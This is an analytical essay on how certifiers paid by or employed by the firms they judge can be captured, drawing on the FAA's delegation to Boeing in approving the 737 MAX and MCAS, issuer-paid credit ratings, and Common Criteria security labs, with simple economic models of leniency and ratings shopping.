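# Capture of delegated certifiers in aviation, credit rating and security evaluation, and its lessons for AI verification

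## Delegated certification and what counts as capture

In delegated certification, a public authority has a private party check products against a public standard but stays answerable for the result. The private party is the certifier, a person or body that judges whether a product meets a standard and whose verdict others rely on. The certified firm is the maker, issuer, vendor or developer of the product being judged. The practice is common. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), lists imported food, children's products, medical devices and workplace electrical equipment among the things private parties assess for American regulators. It also notes that the assessed firms generally hire and pay the assessors.

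In three well-known cases, critics have said that a certifier employed or paid by a firm came to serve that firm. Boeing employees acted for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in certifying the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Credit rating agencies took fees from the sellers of the mortgage bonds they graded before 2008. Computer vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate the security of their products under the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408).

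The question of capture now arises for AI because new laws give private verifiers a public role in assessing AI systems or their developers. Those verifiers will need information, and perhaps fees, from the developers.

### Why governments delegate

The most obvious reason for delegating certification is a shortage of staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) puts the FAA's aircraft certification service at about 1,350 people, overseeing some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing, had about 40. In March 2019, shortly after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the delegated work itself, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft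 Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). That is more than seven times the certification service's existing staff. The estimate may be too high, since the agency was defending its own practice, but even a quarter of that number would nearly triple the service.

More money would not solve the problem, because firms hold much of the knowledge. McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models fields so complex that officials can hardly develop their own expertise and learn mainly by watching the firm. Aviation is such a field, since modern flight controls run on complex electronics and software, and certifiers must judge both the code and the training pilots will need to fly with it.

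Another reason to delegate is speed. Before the Common Criteria, engineers at a division of the US National Security Agency examined secure computer systems. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to get in, and the examination often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. European governments had meanwhile left all but the highest levels of evaluation to commercial laboratories, which the vendor paid and the government regulated, and the Common Criteria adopted that model. Delegation has a similar benefit in aviation, where it gives applicants more flexibility and more control over their schedules, as Elwell (2019) told the Senate in *The State of Airline Safety*. Because delegation is partly meant to speed up approval, problems are hard to see from outside, since an efficient certifier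 and one that approves products without proper scrutiny will both be quick.

### The chain of authority

The public authority that owns the standard is at the top of the chain. The next level is the accreditor, which may be the authority itself or a separate public or private body. It officially recognises certifiers as competent and independent enough to certify, and the accredited certifier then judges the firm. ACUS explains that agencies in most such programmes keep their legal powers and use the certifier's technical findings in their own enforcement. Information and money mostly move up the chain from the firm, in the opposite direction to authority.

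In aviation, the applicant and the delegated certifier can be the same company. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorizes a unit inside a manufacturer to perform certification work on its behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) requires the company to give unit members sufficient authority and to keep conflicting duties "or other interference" away from them, which makes the company responsible for protecting its employees from its own interference. Employees who make findings under an ODA are the FAA's authorized representatives. Elwell insisted that the programme "is not self-certification", because the FAA keeps strict oversight and chooses which decisions to retain. That is a fair description of the law, but the person who makes a delegated finding still draws a salary from the applicant.

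Credit ratings fit the pattern less closely, since no authority asks an agency to approve a bond. But from the 1970s, American regulators wrote rules that depended on the ratings of a few officially recognised agencies, and many institutional investors could buy only what those agencies had rated. In the same period, the agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Pagano and Volpin (2009), in *Credit Ratings Failures*, treat the rules as a delegation of regulatory power, and the rules did have that effect on issuers.

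| | ODA | Issuer-pays ratings | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier? | The company; since 2022 the FAA must approve each new member of an aircraft-design unit | The issuer, among competing agencies | The vendor, among licensed laboratories |
| Who pays? | The company, as employer | The issuer | The vendor |
| Who supplies the information? | Mostly the company | Mostly the issuer | Mostly the vendor |
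| Who sets the scope? | The FAA, by approving the unit's manual and by keeping some findings for itself | The issuer picks the securities; the agency picks the method | Normally the vendor, in a document called the security target |
| Who issues the verdict? | The unit or the FAA, depending on the function | The agency | A government body, on the laboratory's report |
| Who can withdraw authority? | The FAA | The Securities and Exchange Commission, for recognised status | The national authority that licenses the laboratory |

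In all three columns, the firm pays and supplies most of the information. A manufacturer with an ODA cannot look for a more lenient certifier, so it can exert pressure only as the certifiers' employer. The U.S. Code now requires the FAA to vet each person such a manufacturer proposes as a certifier and allows it to rescind approval at any time. An issuer or a vendor can seek opinions from several certifiers and use the most favourable, a practice known as shopping. The vendor also writes the security target, so it can leave its product's weak parts out of the evaluation.

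The bottom row somewhat overstates the authorities' power. The FAA may end an ODA for any reason, but it would then have to find people to do the work. Anderson and Fuloria, writing in the late 2000s, knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had ever lost its licence, no matter how many vulnerabilities were later found in the products it had evaluated.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the process or result in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should, on their account, show three things:

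- an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Few accusations of capture meet this standard. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since with age it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, made by a man with a stake in the matter. The same caution applies to any company memo in which the writer boasts of influence over a certifier.

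For certifiers, the definition of capture should not require intent, because an employee who softens a report to please a manager can bias the verdict without anyone at the firm having planned it. A certifier is captured when its judgements are persistently biased towards the certified firm's interest and away from the public's, so one bad certificate is not enough. Intent is a separate finding. Certifiers are easier to assess than regulators in one respect, because they can usually be judged against a written standard. This is more exact than the statutes passed by a legislature, from which Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest.

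Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They call it corrosive when firms make rules less stringent in their wording, application or enforcement. Certifiers are exposed mainly to corrosive capture, and finding it does not by itself show that delegation should end. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, goes further and argues that the label obscures real advantages of closeness to industry, including access to its information.

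The bias can also lie with the regulator rather than the certifier. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US bank regulator, seemed to court fee-paying banks with the promise of lax rules and let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection, all without the involvement of a private certifier. Conversely, a laboratory can pass poor products while the authority above it honestly believes its reports. An observer can distinguish the two cases by what the authority does once it learns of a bad certificate.

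Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a case is capture. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a set of security requirements that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then had to either attack the work of a laboratory it had licensed or give way, and according to Anderson and Fuloria it gave way. This looks less like capture by French manufacturers than like an authority protecting the reputation of its own scheme, though the harm to road safety would be the same.

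### Bribery and the milder routes

Bribery is the crudest route to capture and probably the easiest to prove, since both sides knowingly exchange money for a verdict. Most allegations about certifiers concern milder influences, such as career incentives. An authorized representative may need the good opinion of a manager whose aircraft is late, and a public official may hope to work for the industry next. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

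Familiarity can have a less visible influence. Kwak argues that regulators favor people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. He draws on experiments in which people assigned to arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group, and Swiss officers in training trusted their own platoon more than others. These experiments are far removed from regulatory decisions, and Kwak relies partly on anecdote to make the connection. In 2010, when a team from the new consumer finance bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive assumed that an employee of the bank's regulator was one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

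Dependence on the firm's information can influence a certifier even without ambition or friendship. A certifier that sees only what the firm provides, and cannot check it, will tend to reach the firm's conclusions in good faith. Kwak concedes that in most cases it is impossible to prove that these kinds of influence were the deciding factor, because people always have several reasons for what they believe.

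### Rival explanations and their signs

A bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. Kwak, a critic of the bank regulators, grants that sound policies sometimes end in disaster. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) adds that an outcome the industry wanted may also have served the public. Most products that pass certification presumably deserve to. When a certificate turns out to be wrong, the cause may be capture, but it may also be honest error, understaffing, deception by the certified firm, or a standard too weak to catch the fault. Each of these causes should leave different evidence.

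If a certifier has been captured, its wrong verdicts tend to favour the firm, and more so when the firm has more to give or withhold, such as a large fee, a credible threat to go elsewhere or a say over promotions. The certifier has the damaging information or could get it by asking, and staff who object are overruled by people with a commercial stake in the verdict. The bias continues after it is discovered, but shrinks when somebody else chooses or pays the certifier, even though the products and the standard stay the same. That reduction is the best evidence of capture, because rival explanations don't predict it unless the new payer also brings more staff, more time or better information.

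A certifier that makes honest errors should not consistently favour the firms it certifies. It will fail some good products as well as pass some bad ones, err as often for small clients as for large ones, and correct itself once it learns of a fault. Two things make this test hard to apply. Wrongly approved products crash or default, whereas wrongly rejected ones disappear from the market, so the errors people notice tend to favour the firm even if the whole set does not. A mistaken assumption that everybody shares, for example about house prices, also pushes all the verdicts one way without anyone favouring a client. Errors that favour firms are therefore weak evidence of capture, and it is more useful to check whether errors are larger for firms with more leverage over the certifier.

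If a certifier is understaffed, one would expect unread documents, skipped tests and thin reports. These should become more common when work piles up and less common after hiring, and they should not favor important clients. The same applies to the authority that oversees the certifier. A 2015 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA holders. But capture can also cause a shortage, if firms have lobbied to keep the overseer small. The FAA asked in 2007 for the power to charge fees for certification, and Congress had still not granted it by 2019. Industry pressure or ordinary budget politics could explain this equally well.

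When a certified firm deceives its certifier, the certifier's files contain false or incomplete data, and its verdict follows reasonably from that data. The certifier reverses the verdict when the truth comes out. The firm also made an effort to conceal information, which would have been unnecessary if the certifier were already willing to ignore problems. The difficult cases are those in which the certifier could have found out but did not ask. Much of the dispute over the approval of MCAS concerns this point.

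If the standard is too weak, the certifier may have done everything right, because any competent and independent body applying it would have passed the same product. Only a change to the standard would change the verdict. For example, the American standards for high-security door locks required resistance to picking for a set time but did not mention bumping, a way of opening a lock with a cut-down key and a soft hammer. Testers therefore certified locks that most burglars could have learned to open. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written those standards themselves. If so, the place to look for capture is the committee that drafted the test, since an honest laboratory would still have certified the locks.

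## Models of a certifier chosen and paid by the firm it judges

The usual defence of certifiers paid by the firms they judge is that dishonesty would ruin them. If investors stopped believing a rating agency's grades, issuers would have no reason to buy them. Lynch (2009) sets out and then attacks this defence in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, and suggests that its appeal may help explain why American rating agencies went largely unregulated until 2006. Because the defence is an argument about incentives, economists can model it and work out when it fails.

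### The price of a lenient verdict

Let g be what a certifier gains from one lenient verdict compared with a strict one. Let p be the chance that the leniency comes to light, and L the loss the certifier then suffers. A certifier that cares only about money stays strict as long as

g < pL

Suppose a laboratory earns $200,000 for a product it passes and nothing for one it fails. If it passes a product that should have failed, there is a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost the laboratory $10 million in lost business. The expected loss of $500,000 exceeds the fee, so the laboratory stays strict. It would become lenient if the chance of discovery fell below 2%.

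Complexity lowers p, because a certifier can plausibly blame an honest mistake when a complicated product fails. At p = 1%, the expected loss is only $100,000, so the bad pass becomes worth giving. Delay lowers the present value of L. If exposure comes ten years later and the laboratory discounts the future at 10% a year, the $10 million loss is worth about $3.9 million today, and pL falls to $193,000, just under the fee. Individual employees may discount more steeply, since they may have changed jobs before anything fails.

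Large clients raise g. A vendor that brings 20 products a year can threaten to take them all elsewhere, so up to $4 million may depend on one verdict, and it would take a 40% chance of exposure to deter the laboratory. A few large clients also dominated the market for mortgage bonds. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage-bond deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined.

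Bolton and colleagues derive a version of the inequality from a model of the ratings business. An agency gets a good or bad reading of a bond and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer would buy a bad rating, so the agency is paid only for a good one, and g is the whole fee. After a bad reading, the chance of exposure, p, is the chance that the bond is bad multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. If the reading is right 80% of the time and 10% of bad bonds default, p is 8%. In a boom, fewer bad bonds default, so p falls.

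In this model, better rating methods have no clear effect on an agency's honesty. A more accurate agency is easier to catch lying, but its good ratings are also worth more to issuers, so it can charge more for an inflated one. The model also assumes that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied, an assumption the paper itself calls "somewhat extreme". In practice an agency can usually claim bad luck, so reputation should restrain it less than it does in the model.

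The size of L depends on how much future business the certifier expects. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates ratings in the last period, because it has no reputation left to protect. In the first period, it stays honest only if it values the future at more than 1/p times the present. If p, the chance of exposure, is 5%, it must value the future at more than twenty times the present. This condition is hardest to meet near the end of a boom, when current fees are high and expected future fees are low. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* adds competition for analysts as another reason the value of a reputation changes from year to year.

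A certifier also needs a financial reason to protect its reputation. Lynch quotes the economist Carl Shapiro, who argued in 1983 that a reputable seller can always raise its short-run profits by cutting quality, and so will keep quality up only if its reputation brings a lasting premium. This is a problem for using competition to discipline certifiers, because competition that drives fees down to cost leaves them with little to lose from a damaged reputation.

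Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examine whether concern for its reputation can keep a rating agency honest. In their model, a single agency can build trust through accurate ratings and later exploit it by collecting fees for inflated ones, so its reputation can move in cycles. They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Pagano and Volpin report that by 2006 Moody's drew 44% of its revenue from structured products, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages, and 32% from corporate bonds. If the model is right, a long clean record is weaker evidence of future honesty than it looks, because the trust it builds also makes a later lapse profitable.

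### Shopping among honest certifiers

A firm can also obtain an inflated verdict from honest certifiers by getting several readings and showing only the highest. Suppose a product's true quality is 60, the pass mark is 65, and each certifier's reading is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A single reading reaches 65 about 16% of the time. If the firm gets three independent readings, the chance that at least one reaches 65 is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%.

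| Chance that a product of quality 60 reaches a pass mark of 65 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.6% | 16% | 31% |
| Best of two | 1.2% | 29% | 52% |
| Best of three | 2% | 40% | 67% |
| Average of three | almost 0% | 4% | 19% |

The last two rows use the same three opinions. With a standard deviation of 5, if the firm had to show all three and they were averaged, the product's chance of passing would fall from 40% to 4%. The harm therefore comes from the firm's freedom to hide opinions, and an inspector who examined any one certifier would find nothing wrong. The calculation assumes that the certifiers err independently. If they all rely on the same data and methods, their opinions will be too similar for the firm to gain much by shopping around, though they may all make the same mistake.

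The table also shows why issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when products are hard to assess. Skreta and Veldkamp used this point in 2009 to explain why, if payment by issuers corrupts ratings, the ratings crisis came thirty years after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s. Until shortly before the crisis, agencies had upgraded bonds more often than they downgraded them. In the model, each agency gives an unbiased forecast, and issuers choose which forecasts to publish. When assets are simple, the forecasts are nearly the same, so issuers gain little by choosing. As assets become more complex, the forecasts differ more, and the published ones rise even though no agency has lowered its standards.

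Issuers could easily shop for ratings because agencies typically charged only for the ratings an issuer chose to publish. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." But the practice fools only people who take a published rating at face value. An investor who sees one rating, and knows the issuer could have asked three agencies, can guess that the other two were less favorable.

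### Trusting buyers and competition

Bolton and colleagues model shopping and lenient verdicts together, and add two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and discount its ratings. Trusting investors believe whatever the agency publishes, and if they see no rating, they keep their prior view that the bond has an even chance of being good. Investors can be trusting without being stupid, for example if they are pension fund managers whose pay depends little on how the bonds perform, or who are allowed to buy only bonds with good ratings.

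When more investors are trusting, an issuer will pay more for a good rating, and the agency has a stronger incentive to inflate it. If the agency inflates the rating, investors as a whole do worse than they would with no agency, because trusting investors buy too much of a bad bond and sophisticated ones stay out of the market. Carpenter and Moss would call this strong capture. The model gives a reason to think that strong capture of a certifier is possible, but data are needed to establish how often it happens.

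In the model, one honest rating agency produces better outcomes than two honest ones, even though two ratings contain more information than one. With two agencies, the issuer can shop for ratings by publishing the good one and suppressing the bad one, so the second agency mostly gives the issuer another chance at a good rating. This result requires a fair number of trusting investors, because issuers don't bother to shop when every investor sees through it. Inflated ratings do more harm than shopping in the model, so two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates them.

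Bolton and colleagues' preferred remedy is for issuers to pay before the agency rates the bond, whatever the outcome, and for agencies to disclose every rating an issuer has paid for. Upfront payment removes the reward for leniency, and disclosure stops ratings shopping. But an agency that already has its money has little reason to work hard, and if nobody can check its effort, its assessments could become no better than chance. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods.

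Pagano and Volpin doubt that upfront fees would be enough, because an issuer can compare the agencies' rating models, work out which will treat it best, and keep returning to that agency without asking for a favour. They also point out that coarse scales make collusion easier. When a scale has only a few grades, an agency can advise an issuer how to design a bond that just reaches the grade it wants, so bonds cluster at the risky end of each grade. A pass-or-fail certificate is the coarsest scale possible, so one would expect the same clustering just above the pass mark. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a trading platform rather than the issuer would hire the agency.

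### Certificates that carry legal privileges

In the models so far, a good rating is valuable because somebody believes it, but it can also be valuable because a rule refers to it. Lynch's example is California, where insurance companies could invest certain funds only in debt that a recognised agency had placed in one of its three highest grades. Such an insurer may want the grade even if it doubts the agency's judgement.

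*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, models ratings that are used both to inform investors and to regulate institutions. In their model, rules favouring highly rated bonds always increase the number of such bonds, but may make ratings either more or less informative. A modest regulatory advantage for these bonds can make ratings more informative, because it makes rating more profitable and so can pay for more careful work. If the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by giving up research and simply selling high ratings.

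This weakens the reputation defence even where nobody is naive. Suppose a top grade on a $500 million bond saves the banks that hold it 0.1% a year in capital costs. The grade is worth $500,000 a year to them whether or not it is accurate, so they will keep paying for it after they stop believing it. L is then small, because an exposed agency loses little business until the regulator withdraws the privilege. The same reasoning applies to a vendor who needs a security certificate to sell to a government department, since the department may only want to know that the certificate exists.

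Efing (2013) models bank rules tied to ratings and finds the largest benefits when regulators keep the rules and also discipline the rating agencies. On this view, regulators can keep using certificates but should not leave it to the market to discipline the certifiers.

### Certifiers inside the firm

An authorized representative at an aircraft manufacturer has only one possible client, so a strict finding may put their career at risk. But they probably know the aircraft better than any outsider could. Political scientists study this kind of trade-off with principal-agent models, in which a principal, such as a legislature, decides whether to delegate a choice to an agent who knows more but wants something different.

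In a simple version, the outcome is the policy chosen plus a chance factor that only the agent can see. If the principal decides alone, it misses its target by the chance factor, so its average squared error is the variance of that factor, σ². If it delegates, the agent corrects for the chance factor but aims at its own target, a distance b from the principal's, so the principal's squared error is b². Delegation is better for the principal when b² < σ², meaning the agent's bias is smaller than the principal's typical error. In McCarty's model, policy moves towards what the firm wants as the field grows more complex, even without bribery.

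A certifier inside the firm can be more accurate on average than an outside one and still wrongly approve more products. Suppose the outside certifier has no bias and a standard deviation of 5, as before, while the inside one has a standard deviation of only 2 but gives readings that average 4 points too high. The outsider's average squared error is 25, and the insider's is 2² + 4² = 20. Yet with a pass mark of 65, the insider passes a product of quality 60 about 31% of the time, roughly twice as often as the outsider. The insider almost never rejects a product of quality 70, whereas the outsider rejects it 16% of the time. The insider is probably the better choice for certifying an office printer. Average accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a certifier for an airliner, because a wrong approval may kill people while a wrong rejection wastes time and money.

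A known bias does much less damage. If the authority knew that the insider's readings ran 4 points high, it could raise the pass mark to 69. The insider would then pass the weaker product less than 1% of the time and the stronger one more than 99% of the time, making fewer errors than the outsider on both. Inside certifiers are therefore most dangerous when the authority cannot measure their bias, or when the bias grows with the pressure on a particular project. Someone independent has to repeat a sample of the work to measure the bias.

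When an aircraft maker's own employees certify its work, concern for its reputation gives the company as a whole good reason to want honest findings, because a fatal crash can cost it far more than a late certificate. But the manager who must meet this year's delivery date may not share that reason.

### When reputation is enough

The reputation defence still has supporters, including Mandel (2020), who argues in *Credit Rating Agencies* that critics overlook the strengths of a system built on transparency and reputation. The best theoretical support is Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay. Cole and Cooley accept that some distortion remains because issuers can hide ratings, but they blame regulators' reliance on ratings more than the fact that issuers pay.

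Lynch replies that markets may not notice biased ratings. A rating is a forecast, so investors can hardly tell a biased one from an unlucky one unless the error is gross. Even if they do notice, they may not punish the agency. The auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but Bolton and colleagues observed in 2010 that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different values of p and L. Reputation should be enough if failures come soon, outsiders can tell careless work from bad luck, no client provides a large share of the certifier's income, and the people who rely on the certificate are free to ignore it. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The bonds are simple, the methods are standardised, and issuers have little room to shop for a better rating because Moody's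 and S&P rate almost every issue. Mortgage securities met few of the conditions.

For Common Criteria laboratories, L seems to be small, since Anderson and Fuloria knew of none that had lost its licence. In aviation, investigators examine crashes so thoroughly that a crash has a good chance of exposing a bad finding. But crashes are rare, and passengers cannot pick a different certifier.

### Predictions that data could refute

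*Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) drew on several of these models to test whether agencies favoured large issuers of mortgage bonds. Because a model that fitted every outcome would be of little use, the table lists the main patterns to look for and the results that would count against each explanation.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
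| Leniency for profit (Bolton and colleagues; Mathis and colleagues) | Errors favour the firm more when it is a large client, the product is complex or business is booming | Errors of equal size for large and small clients with similar products |
| Shopping (Skreta and Veldkamp) | Products with fewer published verdicts fail more often, especially where certifiers tend to disagree | Unpublished verdicts as favourable as published ones |
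| Competition among certifiers (Bolton and colleagues) | Verdicts become less reliable when a new certifier enters | Verdicts become more accurate after entry |
| Legal privilege (Opp and colleagues) | The number of top grades rises when a rule begins to favour them | No change when regulators add or remove the privilege |
| Dependence on an employer | Findings become more lenient as managers gain power over certifiers' careers | Findings unchanged after somebody else takes over pay and promotion |

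Comparing verdicts on large and small clients is more informative than checking whether verdicts become less accurate in a boom, which shared optimism could also cause, if the researcher allows for differences in the clients' products. To separate shopping from leniency, researchers would need the opinions that firms sought but chose not to publish. If those were accurate and the published ones too favourable, the certifiers were honest and the firms' selection caused the bias. Issuers have had no duty to disclose such opinions, so researchers have mostly had to infer shopping from the number of ratings a bond carries.

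## Official inquiries into the approval of the 737 MAX

Outsiders rarely see how certifiers inside a firm do their work, but after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, four official reviews examined how the FAA approved the design. The most detailed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews.

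### How ODA changed the older system

Private companies have done some certification work for the American government since 1956, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA relied heavily on designated engineering representatives, individuals whom it appointed itself. Some worked for manufacturers, and others were consultants who could take any client. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work.

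The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had fully introduced it by 2009. The FAA now delegated its authority to an organisation, and an experienced organisation could appoint the members of its own unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing appointed about 1,500 authorized representatives in this way. The representatives' questions went to Boeing's managers and a group of advisers, who passed on to the FAA's engineers the ones they thought the FAA should see. International reviewers cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a representative could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only to clarify narrow technical points about a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented.

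This arrangement had the sensible aim of sparing the FAA's specialists many routine inquiries. But the managers who screened the questions worked for the applicant, and they could also hold back serious doubts.

The older system had weaknesses too. The FAA could drop a representative who did poor work, but it did so seldom and slowly. In one case, it became concerned about a representative in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001. The main thing ODA removed was the regular contact between the FAA and the people acting for it.

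Only about 80 companies hold an ODA, and 11 of them may certify new designs. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and to review new or safety-critical ones itself, so a company's description of a new feature could influence who examined it.

### How MCAS grew

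In 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward. Their new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

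The original problem arose in a steep, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test. As pilots pulled back on the control column, the resistance slackened, but the rules require a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not fix the problem. It then added MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation he had not commanded, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Certification engineers grade each possible failure by its effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher grade brings stricter demands for reliability and backup. Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as only major because it assumed that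 pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The House committee criticises both Boeing and the FAA for not treating MCAS as safety-critical.

Boeing recorded the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the result, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

In mid-2013, Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. One wrote in a meeting summary that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later replied that its employees had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. The House staff accept that Boeing did not hide the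 existence of MCAS from regulators, and that it is technically part of speed trim. The dispute is therefore about how much Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, which mattered because the FAA looks harder at whatever seems new.

Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In the models of certifiers, this amount is g, the gain from a lenient verdict, which is rarely written into a contract.

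The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design.

The most important change came on 30 March 2016, when the programme's general manager and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign of MCAS. The redesign gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed so that the aircraft would meet the rules on handling near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Teal later told House committee staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it.

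Hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

By then, different parts of the FAA knew very different things:

- The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which handled pilot training, knew that MCAS existed and allowed Boeing to take it out of the manual. It did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
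- The FAA's Boeing office had delegated the certification work on MCAS to Boeing. Boeing neither updated the relevant plans nor told the office about the redesign.
- FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices.

On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot who was trying to set the stabilizer so that the aircraft would hold its course. An authorized representative asked how pilots would cope with repeated activation and false sensor data. His colleagues at Boeing decided that the behaviour broke no requirement and made only minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about his concerns. In January 2017, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

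### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times after take-off from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and survived because a third pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them to cut power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, false sensor data triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

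Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS. The agency let the MAX keep flying for four more months and grounded it three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

A captured agency might well behave like this, but so might one that still believed pilots could handle the fault. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), on the FAA's aircraft certification process, states that Boeing and FAA inspectors had concluded that an MCAS malfunction would look like runaway stabilizer trim, an emergency pilots already trained for. The FAA had certified the aircraft on that assumption and seems to have abandoned it only after a second crew died.

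### How much the FAA delegated

In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The Special Committee, which counted certification plans instead of tasks, also found that the FAA kept most of them at first, judging 35 of 93 suitable for delegation.

The Special Committee attributes the later shift to the FAA's growing confidence in the design and in Boeing. It stresses that the FAA delegated approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, only after several years of review. This is a fair point against blaming delegation alone, since the FAA's own engineers studied the system and did not prevent the fault. But much of their review apparently concerned the earlier and weaker version of MCAS. Once the FAA had delegated the work, it depended on Boeing to report changes to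 the design.

The FAA's Boeing office also had very few staff for its workload. The international reviewers counted 45 employees in 2019, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 authorized representatives, or more than 60 per engineer, and also did its own certification work. It had two technical staff on each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of these staff were new to the field. The Transportation Department's inspector general found nearly the same numbers in a 2020 count.

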